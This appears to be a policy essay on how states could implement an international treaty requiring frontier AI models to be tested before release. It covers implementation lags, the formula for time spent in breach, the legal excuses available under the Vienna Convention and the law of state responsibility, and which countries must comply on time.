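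Two replies in December questioned whether this was enough. According to thezvi, the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, not one or two. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

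The disagreement depends largely on how long the American lead is. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Trump claimed a lead of a year or more. If Scher and colleagues are right, the United States could not slow down alone for even one year without losing its lead, unless chip controls or other measures also slowed Chinese developers. If Trump is right, the United States might gain the lower end of what Amodei asked for by slowing down alone. In either case, a slowdown long enough for ordinary ratification would need China's agreement, so it would have to begin with the kind of agreement it was meant to allow time for. Lifland's proposal avoids this problem only if China responds to an American pause before the lead runs out.

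## Could a state acting in good faith stay compliant?

If AI development does not slow down, a willing state's chances of staying compliant depend largely on the kind of agreement it joins. The three agreements below put the same hypothetical government in very different positions. It hosts a frontier developer, sincerely wants models tested before release, and has a legislature that will eventually pass whatever law this requires. The durations in each case are assumptions. Most are within the range seen for other treaties and the first AI laws, but nobody has measured them for an AI treaty.

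### A two-state agreement under existing powers

Suppose two countries with leading AI developers agree not to let companies release a frontier model unless it has passed a test and received a licence. The agreement binds both countries as soon as they sign it. Assume that existing law lets a minister require such licences, that officials need one month after signature to issue the order, and that the testers need two more months to prepare.

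The state can then be in breach only during the first month, because after that the order blocks releases until the testers are ready. If officials draft the order before the leaders sign, the state can avoid a breach in that month too. The tests would be about three months old at their first use.

The assumption about existing powers is the most likely to fail. American export law let the commerce secretary restrict Anthropic's models within days, but it covers only foreigners, and a company could ask a court to strike down a broader order. Suppose a court did so ten months after signature and the legislature needed 18 months to pass a replacement. If the government introduced its bill only after losing in court, it could not enforce the duty for 18 months, or 30 percent of the first five years. If it had introduced the bill on the day of signature as a precaution, the gap would be only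 eight months.

The other government would also want proof of compliance. Scher and Thiergart, who examined in effect how the United States and China could check each other's AI development, concluded that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. It is also hard to show that the model a company tested is the one it put on sale. Secure areas on AI chips could help to confirm this without revealing the model, but they warned that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. So for some years a state might comply fully but be able to prove it only by admitting foreign inspectors. Some governments would find that harder to accept than the licences.

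### A many-party treaty with fixed rules

Now suppose that fifty states sign a treaty whose main text contains the testing duty, a compute threshold and a list of tests. Assume that the treaty enters into force 36 months after signature, the willing state needs 18 months to pass its law, and its regulator needs another 12 months to hire staff and begin work.

If the government waits until the treaty binds it, the regulator is ready in month 66 and the implementation lag is 30 months. If it starts drafting at signature, the regulator is ready in month 30, six months before the treaty takes effect. Because other states are slow, a willing state has the time it needs. Its legislators may hesitate to burden companies before foreign competitors face the same duty, but they can write the law to take effect on the same day as the treaty.

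A state that joins later gets no such period. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty already in force binds a new party on the date it consents, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A careful state would therefore pass its implementing law before it deposits its ratification.

A willing state could comply with a fixed treaty from the first day, but the rules would already be 36 months old and out of date. If the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, they could by then complete tasks 512 times as long as when negotiators chose the tests. If it doubles every seven months, they could complete tasks about 35 times as long. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a given capability would need 1/27 of the computation it needed when negotiators set the threshold.

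### A many-party treaty that the parties keep revising

To avoid this, the parties could put the threshold and the tests in an annex and revise it regularly. Suppose they adopt a revision every R months, domestic law takes L months from adoption to follow it, and the treaty allows a transition period of T months before it binds. The state is in breach from the day the revision binds it until its law catches up, which is L − T months. If the law is ready first, there is no breach. If the next revision binds the state before it has caught up with the last one, the breach never ends. The share of time in breach is therefore the smaller of 1 and

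max(0, L − T) ÷ R.

| Months between revisions (R) | Months for domestic law to follow (L) | Transition period in months (T) | Share of time in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 0 | 75% |
| 24 | 18 | 12 | 25% |
| 24 | 18 | 18 | 0% |
| 12 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 50% |
| 24 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |

In the fourth row, the state's legislature passes every law that officials draft, but the state is still always in breach. Its compliance record would therefore look like that of a state that did not intend to comply.

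The last row assumes that the legislature has authorized a regulator to adopt each revision, and that the regulator needs three months to do so. A transition period of only three months would then eliminate the breach.

The formula makes compliance look somewhat easier than it would be. With annual revisions and an 18-month transition, it predicts no breach, but it assumes that officials can work on two revisions at once. If they must finish one before starting the next, they complete the first on time, the second six months late and the third a year late. From then on, the state is always in breach unless it skips a revision.

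The formula also treats L as constant, although an election or a crowded legislative calendar can easily add a year. If half of the revisions take 12 months to pass and the other half take 24, the average is still 18 months. But with revisions every two years and an 18-month transition, the state is six months late on half of them and in breach 12.5 percent of the time. The transition period therefore has to be long enough for the slow cases, not just the average one.

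The formula assumes that the treaty requires each party to have the revised rule in its law, which makes it too strict for some treaties. A treaty might require parties only to prevent the release of untested models. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. The ICJ applied this rule to the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. A state whose companies released no untested models during the 18 months would therefore not be in breach, even if it passed its law late. But if it had promised to pass the law by a fixed date, it would be in breach from that date until it did so.

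### What a transition period costs

A long enough transition period lets any willing state comply, but the technology changes in the meantime. If the time horizon of leading models (the length of the tasks they can complete) doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times during an 18-month wait. The models could then complete tasks about 23 times as long as at the start. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 2.6 times, and the tasks would be about six times as long.

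The time horizon measures task length, mostly in software, so these numbers do not mean that models would become 23 times or six times as dangerous. The harm a model can do also depends on its knowledge of subjects such as virology, whether its safeguards work, and who can use it. A large increase in task length might add little danger, while a small improvement might be enough to let an amateur carry out an attack. The numbers are a better guide to how poorly the tests might suit the models, because testers would have chosen those tests for models that could do much less.

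The transition period doesn't change how quickly the willing state acts, only whether its delay counts as a breach. Its law takes 18 months to follow a revision, and its regulator applies the old tests until then, whether the treaty allows 18 months or none. But the transition period can slow faster states. A government that could adopt the revision in three months may lawfully wait another fifteen, and its companies would probably ask it to.

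Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring each party to apply a revision as soon as it reasonably can, and within 18 months at the latest. Such a clause would be harder to enforce than a single date. But the judges in the Habré case were willing to decide what a reasonable time was, and stalling would be easier to notice if a secretariat published each party's schedule.

Revising the treaty more often helps less than shortening the domestic lag. If the lag is L months and revisions come every R months, the average age of the tests a state applies is L + R/2, because the tests are L months old when they enter domestic law and stay in force for another R months. With revisions every two years and an 18-month lag, the average age is 30 months. Annual revisions would cut it to 24 months and double the legislative work. If the parties kept the two-year cycle and the state shortened its lag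 to three months by delegating to a regulator, the average age would be 15 months. A government that cares about the risk, and not only about its compliance record, should probably work on its own procedures before it presses for more frequent treaty revisions.

### Legal excuses for a late state

A willing state that is late may need a legal excuse if another party objects. Senegal could not excuse its failure to prosecute Habré by citing its own law, its finances or its referral of the case to the African Union. International law offers other excuses. Impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances, under Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention, allow a party to withdraw from a treaty or suspend it. Force majeure and necessity, under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, leave the treaty in force and excuse a breach for as long as the cause lasts.

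The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* judgment (1997) deals with three of the four. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, largely because it feared environmental damage, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. It pleaded necessity, impossibility and changed circumstances, and the judges rejected all three. Bekker (1998) notes in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia), Judgment* that the Vienna Convention did not directly apply, because both states had ratified it only after making the 1977 treaty, so the court relied on customary law. This makes the case more useful for AI treaties, because the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention.

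Impossibility has the narrowest conditions. Something indispensable for carrying out the treaty must have permanently disappeared or been destroyed, and a temporary impossibility justifies only suspension. States negotiating the Vienna Convention considered extending Article 61 to governments that could not make payments because of serious financial difficulties. They accepted that such difficulties might excuse non-payment, but not that they were a reason to end or suspend a treaty. A state with a slow legislature has lost nothing that the treaty needs. A state might have a case for suspension if a fire destroyed the only laboratory able to run the tests the treaty requires, but only until it could use another.

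The speed of AI development would be a weak basis for a claim of changed circumstances. Article 62 requires a change that the parties did not foresee, that removes an essential basis of their consent, and that radically transforms their remaining obligations. Hungary argued that knowledge of the environment had advanced since 1977. The International Court of Justice replied that this was not "completely unforeseen" and that the treaty contained clauses designed to accommodate such developments. Parties to an AI treaty would have an even weaker argument, because they would have negotiated it in response to rapid progress, and a clause for revising the annex would prove that they expected change.

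Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties have. It is doubtful that a court would agree, because the parties would still owe the same tests and limits, and only the disadvantage of complying would have grown. Negotiators could also easily foresee this change, as Finke does. He recommends a withdrawal clause for extraordinary events, which would protect a worried party better than Article 62. A state that only needs more time to implement the treaty has no reason to leave it.

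Force majeure is closer to what a late state would want to plead. It requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. The United Nations' commentary excludes performance that has merely become more difficult, for example because of a political or economic crisis, and situations caused by the state's own neglect. After two French agents helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, France promised New Zealand that it would keep them on the Pacific island of Hao, but it took both back to Paris and did not return them to the island. In 1990 the arbitrators in the case held that force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, and that a greater burden is not enough.

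The legislature is part of the state, so its delay in voting is not beyond the state's control. In a 1991 case, Burundi pleaded that it could not comply, and arbitrators rejected the plea because the state's own decision had caused the supposed impossibility. A cyberattack that disabled the testing agency for a month might count as beyond the state's control, if the agency had taken reasonable precautions. It would excuse the lost month but not a year of delay before the attack.

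Necessity applies when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and when doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of other states. The commentary gives the example of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other measures failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn its remaining oil, and no other government protested. In an older case, the Ottoman Empire pleaded financial distress as the reason it was late in paying a debt to Russia. The arbitrators accepted that such a plea was possible in principle, but thought it a clear exaggeration to claim that paying 6 million francs would have endangered the empire.

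A government that was late to regulate AI would usually fail several of these conditions. It could have hired or borrowed testers, or blocked releases until it had some, so delay was not its only option. It would also have contributed to the problem by starting late, and letting untested models go on sale might harm the essential interests of other states. The plea would be strongest in an emergency. If an attack were disabling a country's hospitals and only an untested model could stop it, the government might be excused for releasing that model, but not for the missing law.

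The International Court of Justice held that even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the treaty remains in existence and the duty to comply revives as soon as the necessity ends. A continuing breach lasts for as long as the state fails to comply without a valid excuse, and in the French case the arbitrators said that the length of the breach affects how much reparation the state owes.

A government that knows it will be late therefore does better to ask for an extension before the deadline passes. Article 57 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties suspend a treaty's operation for one state if all of them consent, so in a treaty with fifty parties a single refusal would block the request. A treaty clause letting a majority grant extensions would help a sincere state more than any of the four excuses.

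### Which states have to be on time

The United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so a testing treaty could work even if most other parties implemented it late. But if either country implemented a revision 18 months late, many of the most important models could miss the new tests.

Delay by one of the two leading states could also have more serious legal consequences. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, when a party commits a material breach of a treaty between two states, the other may suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of every party. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, and a testing treaty among rivals would probably be similar if either leading state stopped testing. A delay of a few months in adopting a revision might not be a material breach, but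 a delay of years could give the other leading state a lawful reason to stop testing too.

How much delay the American and Chinese governments could tolerate in each other depends on how much the treaty slows their developers. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If testing held back each release by two months and only American developers complied, their lead in released models would shrink to five months, which the American government might accept for a while. If a demanding test held models back by seven months, the lead would disappear. The two governments should therefore allow each other less time to implement the duties that slow developers the most, although those duties also need the most preparation.

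Late implementation in other countries would become more dangerous if developers could move there. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and Finke puts the fastest plan for a very large one at twelve months. If a country with no testing law took 18 months to pass one, a developer could build there and train models for six to fourteen months before the law applied. The developer would still need a large number of advanced chips, so the governments that control their production and export could prevent this. A few chip-producing countries, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, would therefore also have to implement the treaty on time.

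Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. That number would rise again if developers spread each training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones. Many countries that could safely implement a treaty late today might then have to meet its deadlines.

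Freely downloadable models are another risk, because a company in a state that is late to implement the treaty could remove a model's safeguards or train it further and offer the result worldwide. Passing the law on time would at least stop companies from doing this openly, though individuals could still do it on rented computers.

The parties could therefore give most states a long transition period and the few crucial ones a short one. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries ten more years to meet its limits on the main chemicals. To prevent developers from moving to countries with later deadlines, those countries could ban training runs above the threshold from the start, until they have a working regulator. Such a ban needs only a short law and no testers. A country without large data centres would give up very little by passing it before ratifying the treaty.
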